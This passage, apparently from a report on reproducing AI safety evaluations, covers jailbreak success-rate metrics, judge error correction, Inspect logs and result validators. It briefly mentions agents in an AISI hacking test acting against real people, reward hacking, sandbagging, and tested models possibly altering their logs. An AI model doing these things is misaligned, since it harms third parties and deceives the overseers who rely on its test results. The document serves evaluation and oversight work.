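| All five attempts | 0 ÷ 200 | 0% |
| First attempt only | Depends on which attempts came first | 0% to 9.0% |

Two of these rules give 3.0%, so two laboratories can report the same number without having measured the same thing. The average is reasonable for estimating how often a single request gets through, and "any success" is better when an attacker will keep trying.

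A reader can't work out the 9.0% from the 3.0% without the log. The formula 1 − 0.97⁵ gives 14.1% because it assumes that every prompt is equally likely to succeed. Applying the same formula to each prompt's own success rate and averaging the results gives 6.9%. Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of estimate is biased.

Harnesses also have different defaults for scoring repeated attempts. The widely used lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first attempt unless the user chooses another rule, according to its *Scoring & Metrics* documentation. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, averages the attempts by default, and its *Scoring Metrics* documentation lists alternatives that include most of the rules in the table. A definition that doesn't state the rule could therefore produce different numbers in the two programs.

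Naming the rule may not be enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" for different calculations. Suppose the five attempts at each prompt used five different jailbreak templates. Some papers would count a prompt as a success if any template worked, which gives 9.0%. Others would report the success rate of the best template, which could be from 3.0% to 9.0%, depending on how the successes were spread across the templates.

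### Errors, refusals and missing grades

Suppose that 40 of the 970 attempts recorded as safe were server errors, so the model never answered. Excluding them changes the rate per attempt to 30 ÷ 960, or 3.1%. The change is small here, but counting errors as safe answers always favors the model, and a system that crashed on every request would get a perfect score.

The effect on the rate per prompt depends on how the errors were distributed. If they removed all five attempts at eight prompts, the rate would be 18 ÷ 192, or 9.4%. If they removed one attempt at each of 40 prompts, it would stay at 9.0%, although those prompts had only four chances to succeed. The order of averaging also matters. If none of those 40 prompts had a success, averaging within each prompt first would still give 3.0%, while pooling the attempts gives 3.1%.

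Inspect's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer as incorrect, and keeps it in the denominator, if the tested model gives it in the wrong format. It leaves out answers for which the judge model gives an unreadable verdict or the scoring software crashes. In its worked example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one unreadable verdict, so the accuracy is 1/2. If the error happened while the model was working, and the evaluator chose to grade the unfinished work as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

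Inspect can store a short code with each score, such as "refusal", "no_response" or "grader_failed", so another program can apply a different rule later. But missing grades don't always appear in the summary counts. If a prompt has one correct attempt and one that the judge couldn't grade, Inspect by default gives the prompt an average of 100% and counts no prompts as ungraded. A checker would need the records of individual attempts to find the missing grade.

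A metric's definition needs a rule for handling refusals. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness tests often drop refusals as missing data, which hides cases where a model refuses some groups of people more than others. They want evaluators to publish how they define a refusal, whether they included refusals in the results, and the refusal rate for each group. The same disclosures would help with most safety numbers.

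### One loss, two perplexities

Published results have the same problem with denominators. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is calculated from the model's loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. The evaluator divides the total loss by the length of the text and raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the result. The denominator can be the number of words or the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, which are often shorter than words.

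Batzner and colleagues compare two programs that calculate perplexity on WikiText, a standard text collection. For each model, both programs compute the same total loss.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

The two Llama figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, since 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8. The unit also affects how models compare. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

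Researchers often use perplexity, which isn't a safety number, to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If someone measured the original model's perplexity per word and the compressed model's per token, a damaged model could seem to have improved. The lm-evaluation-harness avoids some of this confusion by giving word perplexity and byte perplexity separate names.

### How uncertain is the 3%?

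The laboratory probably cares about harmful requests in general, and another 200 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the standard error for independent results and for results in related groups.

If all 1,000 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of attempts. For the invented test, that is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points.

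The attempts aren't independent, though, because a prompt that works once is more likely to work again. Three prompts produced 12 of the 30 successes. A clustered standard error allows for this by treating each prompt's attempts as a group. At a rate of 3%, a prompt with five attempts should have 0.15 successes on average. The evaluator subtracts 0.15 from each prompt's number of successes, squares the difference, and adds up the squares.

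| Successes at the prompt | Prompts | Difference from 0.15 | Squared | Squared × prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 4.0950 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 8.6700 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.85 | 3.4225 | 10.2675 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.85 | 14.8225 | 44.4675 |
| Total | 200 | | | 67.5 |

The clustered standard error is √67.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0082, or 0.82 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 1.4% to 4.6%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given 1.9% to 4.1%, which is too narrow because the 1,000 attempts give only about as much precision as 430 independent ones.

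The difference can be larger in real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the clustered one was three times as large.

More attempts at the same prompts would reduce the standard error only a little. In the invented test, unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 0.70 points, because the choice of prompts would still add random error. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to about 0.58.

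If the laboratory cared only about these 200 prompts, their selection would add no uncertainty, and the standard error would be about 0.44 points. The 0.54 is therefore wrong for either purpose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. With a bare "±", readers can't tell whether the interval includes uncertainty from prompt selection.

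The simple formula also fails when there are no successes, because it gives a standard error of zero. Inspect recommends the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If there were no successes on any of the 200 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%, so observing no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%.

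When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. Suppose both have a standard error of 0.82 points. If a program treats the two results as independent, the models' rates have to differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be significant. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them prompt by prompt reduces this to 1.6 points. To do that, the program needs both models' scores on every prompt, not just their published averages.

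### The judge is part of the metric

Graders can disagree widely about identical answers, so the definition should include the judge's exact version, full prompt and cutoff. It should also state what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models, and only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or let the grader decide.

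The judge's prompt can greatly change a model's measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade six models' answers to the HarmBench items. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Even changing only the wording, with the same structure and style of instructions, could move a model's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

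GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 was almost always the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest. Copyright requests seem to account for most of the variation. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. But the average rate for the latter was only 5.5%, so 4.3 points is still a large relative change. Zhang had no human grades, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

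Switching to a different judge can reverse a comparison. The attack that Wan and colleagues ran on Llama 3 scored 1.9% with HarmBench's classifier and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The same attack on Llama 2 scored 4.4% with the classifier and 3.5% with the tool, so Llama 2 looks easier to attack under the classifier and Llama 3 under the tool. The hand labels show no significant difference between the models. HarmBench's classifier had missed many harmful answers about misinformation from Llama 3, and OpenAI's tool had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. One person made the hand labels, but flagging a refusal as harmful is clearly an error.

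Reporting how often a judge agrees with people can be misleading. OpenAI's tool agreed with the hand labels on 92.3% of the 1,040 answers, which sounds excellent. A grader that called every answer safe would have agreed on 95.4%, because only 48 answers were harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. OpenAI's tool scored 0.21, and the best grader scored 0.81. Two judges can also have a low kappa with each other even when most of their labels match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports one category in which a judge gave the same safety labels as the other judges about 85% of the time, but its average kappa was only 0.02.

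It's more useful to report *t* and *f* from the formula by Chouldechova and colleagues, the shares of harmful and safe answers that the judge flags as harmful, because a program can then correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978, which amounts to solving that formula for the true rate. If *r* is the reported rate, then:

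corrected rate = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Suppose the judge in the invented test catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%, so nearly two-thirds of the reported 3.0% came from the judge's mistakes. With these error rates, the reported rate would be too high whenever the true rate is below about 17%, as it is for many safety numbers.

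The correction adds uncertainty because *t* and *f* are estimates too. If the laboratory had estimated them from 50 harmful and 200 safe answers labeled by hand, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and its 95% interval would run from zero to about 4%. With 2,000 safe answers instead of 200, the standard error would fall to about 1.0 point. When the rate is low, most of the hand-labeled answers should therefore be safe ones.

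"Any success" rates are especially vulnerable to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of five safe answers 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). A model that never gave harmful help would then score, on average, slightly worse than the 9.0% in the example.

Attacks that make many attempts can exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that people considered only 1,437 of 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, although an automatic judge had flagged all of them. Many of the answers came from such attacks. They were all produced by deliberate attacks on four open models, so the share could be quite different in a laboratory's own tests.

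The judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. If two models are equally safe but the judge wrongly flags 1% of one's safe answers and 3% of the other's, they will get different scores, and applying the same correction to both won't remove the difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore advises evaluators to justify any shared correction and to say whether they estimated the judge's errors separately for each model. For a system card, that means hand-labeling some of the new model's answers before every release, since error rates measured on earlier models may no longer apply.

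## Recording the model, the test environment and the raw outputs

A metric definition specifies only how a safety number is calculated. To check the number, someone also needs the outputs that went into it and a record of what produced them. The table shows what that record could contain for the invented test, in which a laboratory sends 200 harmful prompts to a model five times each. No existing standard requires all of these fields, but harnesses already log many of them, and recording several of them would have settled disputes over published scores.

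| Field | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Model version | Dated snapshot, with a hash of the weights |
| System prompt | Full text |
| Safeguards | Input filter off, output filter off |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1; at most 4,000 tokens per answer |
| Difference from the released model | Same weights, but customers also get both filters |
| Harness | Name, version and commit; no unsaved edits |
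| Container | Digest |
| Dataset | Version, hash and the 200 item IDs |
| Scaffold and tools | None |
| Limits | One answer per attempt; 10 minutes |
| Network access | None |
| Serving | The laboratory's own servers, with the software version, numerical precision and type of chip |

### Identifying the model

A hash of the weights identifies a model more exactly than its name does. Anyone can download an open model and calculate the hash. Only the laboratory can do this for a closed model, but publishing the hash still commits the laboratory to one set of weights. An auditor with access to its servers could later check that the weights match the hash. Comparing two hashes can't show how similar two models are, so the record also needs a plain description of how the tested model differs from the released one.

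Models built on the same checkpoint can behave very differently, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. The record should therefore list each safeguard separately, with its version and whether it was on. It should also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A laboratory that wants to keep the prompt secret can publish its hash, which at least shows whether two tests used the same one.

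Reasoning effort and sampling settings can each be recorded in one line. A difference in reasoning effort explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had two scores on ExploitBench. Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Published results often omit these details. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats and calculated how often each format filled in each field. On average, the formats gave the model's name 100% of the time, but the temperature and the maximum answer length only 23% of the time.

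### Rebuilding the environment

Programmers usually track code with Git, which gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier. With the identifiers for the harness and test commits, a checker can retrieve the exact code, unless someone ran it with uncommitted edits. The harness version matters even when the test stays the same. For example, AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) recently fixed a fault in Inspect that made some cut-off logs appear empty.

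When a test involves running code, evaluators often put it in a container, a package that holds a program together with the system files it needs. The container's digest is a hash of that package. Recording only the recipe for building the container isn't enough, because an instruction to install a common tool usually fetches whatever version is current that day. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), a post by the developers of a document security tool, gives a recipe that takes packages from a dated archive, so it produces the same digest every time as long as the archive's servers keep working. A laboratory could also keep a copy of the finished container, which is simpler and doesn't depend on anyone else's servers.

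The record needs to identify the exact scaffold because there is no standard way to correct for its effect. In the CORE-Bench results that Batzner and colleagues examined, one Claude Opus model was much more accurate with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, the scaffold from the benchmark's creators, while another was less accurate with Claude Code. Evaluators also tend to adjust prompts and tools as they test. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that history, readers can't tell how many prompts a laboratory tried.

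According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones, and some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that saves money by stopping a test once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The number of attempts may then vary between items, so the record needs the stopping rule as well as any token and time limits. Token limits are easier to reproduce than time limits, because an agent gets less done in an hour on a slow server.

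Network access should have its own field. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 for which AISI gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming. An identical model could therefore score differently on the same hacking challenge before and after the change.

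The record should also identify the serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers. The same weights can give different results with different providers or software versions. Yet 98% of the individual results that Batzner and colleagues collected omit the platform or list it as unknown.

### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect is a useful example because outside testers rely on it. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another organization that tests advanced models, uses it for all new evaluations, according to AISI. Inspect automatically writes a log for every test, which gives evaluators much of the record. The table summarizes the fields in *inspect_ai.log*, AISI's reference page for the log format, and the information they omit.

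| Part of the record | Logged by default | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, settings, any custom server address, and cases where a fallback model stepped in | Hash of the weights; safeguards on the provider's side |
| Harness and scaffold | Commit, package versions, arguments, and whether the code had unsaved edits | The unsaved edits themselves |
| Container | Type and configuration file | Digest |
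| Dataset | Name, location, item IDs, and each item's prompt and target answer | Hash |
| Limits | Tokens, messages, turns, time and cost, with any changes during the run | |
| Hardware | | Type of chip |
| Outputs | Messages, tool calls, scores, errors and retries | Most raw requests and responses |

Most of these gaps are easy to fill. The log has a free-form metadata field where an evaluator could put the hash of the weights, the container's digest and the type of chip. The missing dataset hash matters little for a simple question-and-answer test, since the log includes the questions, but it matters more for agents, which may work with large files that the log only lists.

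An outside tester's log won't show any filter or instructions that the provider adds on its own servers. But Inspect stores the ID that many providers assign to each request, so a tester with a surprising result can ask the provider to look up what happened.

For a published safety number, the Inspect default most worth changing is how it logs raw requests. According to AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The log still contains the whole conversation in the harness's own format, but if the harness dropped a setting before sending a request, the raw request would be the best evidence of the mistake. The default saves storage, because an agent's requests usually repeat the entire conversation so far. A run with 100 turns that each add one message would send 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages in total.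 Full logging now takes much less storage than it used to, because newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once. AISI has seen logs of typical agent tests shrink to about a tenth of their former size.

Evaluators can also edit a log after the test. AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that excludes chosen items from the results. In the invented test, three prompts produced 12 of the 30 harmful answers. Excluding those prompts would leave 18 harmful answers in 985 attempts and lower the rate from 3.0% to 1.8%. Inspect keeps the old scores in the log, with the name of the person who excluded them and the reason, so anyone with the log could restore the prompts. If a system card printed only the 1.8%, its readers would not know that any prompts had been excluded.

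The edit history helps honest evaluators, but it doesn't prevent deliberate tampering. Inspect rewrites the log file in place, and someone could alter it directly without using the editing commands. A later comparison would reveal this only if the laboratory had signed the original log's hash. Evaluators must also keep logs where the tested model can't alter them. This is a reason not to run agents in Inspect's "local" sandbox, which AISI's *Sandboxes* describes as sharing a file system with the evaluation.

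Outsiders can recompute Inspect's built-in metrics from a log without running the laboratory's code. If the laboratory wrote its own metric, outsiders have to run its code to use Inspect's recomputation tool, and AISI warns them to do that only with logs they trust. With a precise written definition of the metric, they can write their own program to compute it instead.

### Reading the outputs

A complete log is useful only if someone examines it. In September 2025, eight staff members at the UK and US government AI institutes gave feedback on Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. According to the funding site Manifund, the problems they reported included silent failures, such as poorly set up tools and unnoticed reward hacking. An agent with a broken tool may fail every task and seem too incapable to be dangerous. The fault would not be apparent from the score, but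 the tool's error messages would be in the log.

The longest logs are too long for anyone to read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyze a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take about 16 weeks of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore use language models to label and summarize what the agents did. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this gives analysts a lot of freedom in how they interpret a run, which makes the analysis harder to reproduce. Their software keeps the list of behaviors to look for in a reusable file and links each label to the part of the log it came from.

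The same care should apply to any safety number that comes from reading transcripts. Anthropic's 43% figure for evaluation awareness, for instance, depends on an AI investigator and a judge, so a checker would need their versions, prompts and outputs as well as the original transcripts.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

Even with a complete record, a re-run probably won't produce the same text, because of random sampling and rounding. Rounding can change the answer to a prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token.

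Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs billions of additions for each token. Because the computer rounds the results, the order of the additions can change the total. That order can depend on the chip, the serving software and how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't prevent these rounding differences.

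KDnuggets' *6 Docker Tricks to Simplify Your Data Science Reproducibility* warns that differences in processors and graphics drivers can change results even inside the same container. The judge model adds variation, and agents add more because one different command early in a task can lead to a completely different attempt.

A checker should therefore compare rates instead of exact answers. For the invented test, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.44 points if the prompts stay the same. The re-run has about the same error, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of 0.44 × √2, or about 0.62 points. If nothing had changed, about 95% of re-runs would give a rate between 1.8% and 4.2%. A result of 6% would suggest that the record was wrong or left out something important.

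*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals check new tests, using a rougher margin. Contributors run a leading model on part of the test and compare the result with the published one. A gap of more than 5% requires an investigation. Such gaps are fairly common, because authors often don't publish details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint (the address through which they reached the model).

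If the 5% margin means percentage points, it is reasonable for a score near 60% but almost useless for a low compliance rate. A re-run of the invented test could give anything from 0% to 8% and still pass. Contributors also often save money by testing only 10% to 20% of the items or spending at most $100, which makes the comparison even noisier.

### Re-running HELM

Batzner and colleagues tested how well older records support a re-run. They ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's official records item by item, which was possible because HELM had released results for individual items. They found three kinds of mismatch.

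On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched, and the researchers attribute the mismatches to random sampling. Those mismatches could change the overall score by up to 8 points, or not at all if the gains and losses cancelled out. Agreement of 92% isn't necessarily impressive, because if a model got a random 4% of the items right each time, two runs would agree about that often by chance, mostly because both would be wrong.

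The official records for a reasoning test contained only empty answers from Pythia, an open model, and HELM had scored them all as zero. In the re-run, Pythia gave actual answers and scored low but above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute the empty answers to the way the model was served. In a capability test, this fault makes a model look slightly worse than it is, but in a refusal test it could make a model look perfectly safe.

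The researchers couldn't compare any scores on a test of matching product listings, because the official run and the re-run had used different items despite following the same HELM recipe. The data-processing software had started returning rows in a different order, which changed the items the recipe selected. A record with only the dataset's name and the recipe would have looked complete but pointed to the wrong items. A hash of the selected items would have exposed the change.

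Some smaller disagreements remained after the researchers accounted for these problems. When a record lacks details of the serving software, someone comparing two runs can see that they differ but often can't tell why.

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that hosts Every Eval Ever, is working on these problems with AISI. Ghosh (2026) presented the joint work on September 22 in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*. Every Eval Ever already has a program that converts AISI's Inspect logs into its own records, including individual answers where the log has them. It has similar programs for HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness, whose log formats are otherwise incompatible with Inspect's and with each other.

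Conversion makes results easier to compare, but it can't restore missing information. If an Inspect log has no container digest, the converted record won't have one either. Every Eval Ever does handle changes better than an ordinary log, because contributors can't edit a record after the repository accepts it and have to publish a correction or retraction separately. If two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, the repository keeps both.

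### Should laboratories publish every answer?

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely publish individual answers, because nobody can properly judge what a test measures from its overall score. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. They used it to find poor questions and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to.

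The OpenEval archive includes safety tests such as Do-Not-Answer and SafetyBench. Each entry contains the prompt, the answer, the model's settings, the score and any judge model used, but less information about how the evaluator ran the model. A sample entry on the website identifies the judge only as "gpt-4o," a name that has been used for several versions.

Item-level results can also help outsiders check which model they are using. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Its statistical method could detect when a provider had changed the model behind its public service, and could detect simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

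If laboratories published their item-level results, an outsider might be able to ask a released model a few dozen of the same questions and see whether its answers fit the pattern in the system card. A mismatch wouldn't prove the laboratory had lied, because different safeguards could also cause one, but the check would be a cheap way to decide which results deserve a full re-run. Sharing results also avoids the expense of repeating tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating those in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the expensive agent tests.

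The usual objection to publishing test items is that models may train on them. Jiang and colleagues think this problem is manageable compared with the harm of basing decisions on results that nobody can trust. Their argument is strong for the widely used benchmarks in OpenEval, because most of those questions are already public, but weaker for a laboratory's private biology test, which could lose much of its value if its questions were published. The International Network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

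Logs can also contain information about real people. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real ChatGPT conversations. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs of its hacking challenge, so their logs may include details about the targets. Error messages also need checking, because one of Inspect's optional debugging settings can put private data, such as keys to paid services, into the log.

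Dangerous content is the hardest problem. A checker would most want to read the 30 harmful answers in the invented test, but the laboratory also has the best reason to withhold them, because each shows a prompt that worked and may contain instructions that could hurt someone.

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of scores without any text. For the invented test, the table would have 1,000 rows, each with a prompt ID, an attempt number, a score and a code for any error or exclusion. Anyone could use it to recompute the 3.0% average, the 9.0% rate for any success in five attempts and the clustered standard error. They could also see if the laboratory had excluded three awkward prompts. Checking the judge's decisions would still require the answers.

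An attacker would learn almost nothing from the IDs of private questions. For a public benchmark, an attacker could see from the table which requests had worked, but could usually learn that by trying them on the released model. The main exception is a test with the safeguards off, where the table could reveal weaknesses that are hidden in the public version. In that case, the laboratory could replace the benchmark's IDs with random ones and shuffle the rows. With that precaution, it has little reason not to publish a score table with almost every safety number.

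## Checking the record automatically before publication

Once a laboratory has a metric definition, a run log and a score table, a validator can check them against each other and the draft system card before anyone outside sees the number. No existing standard has every rule needed to check a safety number, but the EvalEval Coalition already applies some of the rules to public AI results, and the hardware industry and psychology journals have used others for years.

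### A common file for results

Every Eval Ever stores each test run in one structured file. The table shows the five blocks of information that Batzner and colleagues define, filled in for the invented test of 200 prompts with five attempts at each.

| Block | What it records | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a run or a document | The model's developer; a run |
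| Model | Name, developer and how the tester reached the model | Dated snapshot on the laboratory's own servers |
| Configuration | Temperature, answer length and similar settings | Temperature 1; at most 4,000 tokens |
| Results | Score, metric, direction, range and uncertainty | 3.0%; lower is better; standard error 0.82 points |
| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, answers and scores | 1,000 rows |

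The direction field would have shown whether Claude Mythos Preview's 80% was a rate of honesty or dishonesty. If the individual items are in a separate file, the main record can hold that file's checksum (a hash) and row count, so a program can detect whether someone has changed the file or cut it short.

The format suits capability benchmarks better than safety tests. It has no top-level field for safeguards, so an evaluator has to put "input filter off" among the free-form extras, where the validator won't check for it. The file of individual items also requires the text of each prompt. A laboratory that wanted to publish only scores and random IDs would have to release them separately or fill the prompt field with placeholders.

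Contributors can run the validator on their own computers. When they submit results, a bot checks the changed files and posts its findings as a comment, according to the code of the EvalEval Coalition's *EEE Validator*. The bot looks for missing files or fields, wrong data types and values outside the permitted list. It also warns about likely duplicates, but maintainers can still accept them because two genuine runs of the same test can look alike.

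A required field can be filled in and still be uninformative. Reuel and colleagues reproduce a record of a HELM result in which the harness version is "unknown". A validator for safety numbers should treat "unknown" as a missing value.

Records are permanent, so a contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new one, and the old record gets a link to it. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. With this system, anyone who had stored Claude Opus 4's original 5% hacking rate could have followed a link to the corrected 19%. The procedure had not yet been tested in a dispute when Batzner and colleagues described it. Adding a link inside the old file changes its hash, so keeping the links in a separate index would be safer.

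Batzner and colleagues measured how often the 31 reporting formats in the repository filled in particular fields:

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark or source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Sample size for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

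These averages count each format equally, however many results it supplied. If each result counts equally instead, the inference platform is known for about 2% of results. The research-paper site alphaXiv supplied 71% of the results, so it strongly affects that figure. Under either method, people usually record what they tested and what it scored, but not how they ran it.

### What "verified" means

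Hugging Face introduced a simpler format, Community Evals, in February 2026. Anyone can propose a score for a model's page, and the score also appears on the benchmark's leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, the only required fields are the benchmark, the task and the value. Its two examples give values of 20.90, presumably a percentage, and 0.412, presumably a proportion, but the format has no field for the unit. A program that read 0.412 as a percentage would understate the score a hundredfold.

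Hugging Face labels a result "verified" if a valid token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect. Evaluation Cards, the EvalEval Coalition's site for reading results, uses the same label but requires only that an organization submit the result through its own Hugging Face account, according to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer could therefore get that checkmark for an invented number.

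The EvalEval Coalition also has a program, described in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, that copies results from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face. It checks the hashes of the records, looks for scores already on the model's page, and flags any that conflict. A person must review its report and type a confirmation before anything is published. So far it handles four benchmarks, none of which is a safety test. A model's author can hide results on the model's page, including unflattering ones from outsiders, but the full record stays in Every Eval Ever.

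### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards combines the records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It then calculates four signals to help readers judge each result. The table gives the rules that Reuel and colleagues used in their June 2026 paper.

| Signal | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run this test again? | Flag the result if the temperature or maximum answer length is missing; agent tests also need the harness, plan and limits |
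| Completeness | How well is the benchmark documented? | Average the scores for 28 fields, each from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) |
| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Label it as coming from the developer, an outsider or both together, and show whether anyone else reported it |
| Comparability | Do the reported scores agree? | Flag scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range between setups or between reporters |

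The coalition has since changed the reproducibility rule. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the rule now covers a broader list of eight items: decoding (how the model chooses its words), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. But each item counts as disclosed if any one of several fields is filled in. For example, a sample size alone is enough for the test set, even if nobody could tell which questions the sample contained.

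The new rule requires the number of attempts only for agent tests, so a jailbreak result with 392 tries per request could pass without reporting that number. The validator also doesn't require a reasoning budget if the record doesn't indicate whether the model used extended reasoning, so an evaluator can avoid a flag by disclosing less. A rule for safety numbers should require an explicit "no" or "not applicable" instead of allowing these fields to be left blank. The eight items also omit the safeguards, the system prompt and the judge model.

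The comparability threshold is too wide for low rates, as is the margin the maintainers of Inspect Evals use. A compliance rate could rise from 3% to 7.9% without triggering a flag.

The formula for comparing reporters also doesn't match the example given for it. The formula groups results by type of reporter (developer, outsider or collaboration) and looks for differences between the groups. Reuel and colleagues illustrate such a difference with Llama 3.2's scores on MMLU-Pro, which were 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Both are outsiders to Meta, the model's developer, so the formula as written would put them in one group and flag nothing. The software presumably compares organizations instead. Someone who programmed the rule from the formula would get a different count than someone who programmed it from the example.

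The Llama gap might come from comparing different models, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes. Matching names often causes errors in this kind of work. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type by hand and found that their software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, but only 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. These errors can produce a false alarm when two different benchmarks are matched to the same name, or hide a real conflict when one benchmark is split into two.

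### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the four signals to the public results they had collected by June 4, 2026. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. Most lacked both the maximum answer length (missing from 95.6%) and the temperature (93.9%). None of the agent tests had the fields for the plan and limits filled in. Developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and outsiders 16.6%, but this comparison covers only the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. Overall, 98.2% of pairs had only one reporter.

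The collection isn't a representative sample. It contains only results that someone contributed or a program gathered, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models. A missing field also doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret, because the developer might have given the temperature in a footnote that was never copied into the structured record. The 0.0% is therefore best read as the share that a program can find, which is the relevant share for an automatic check but may understate how much developers disclosed.

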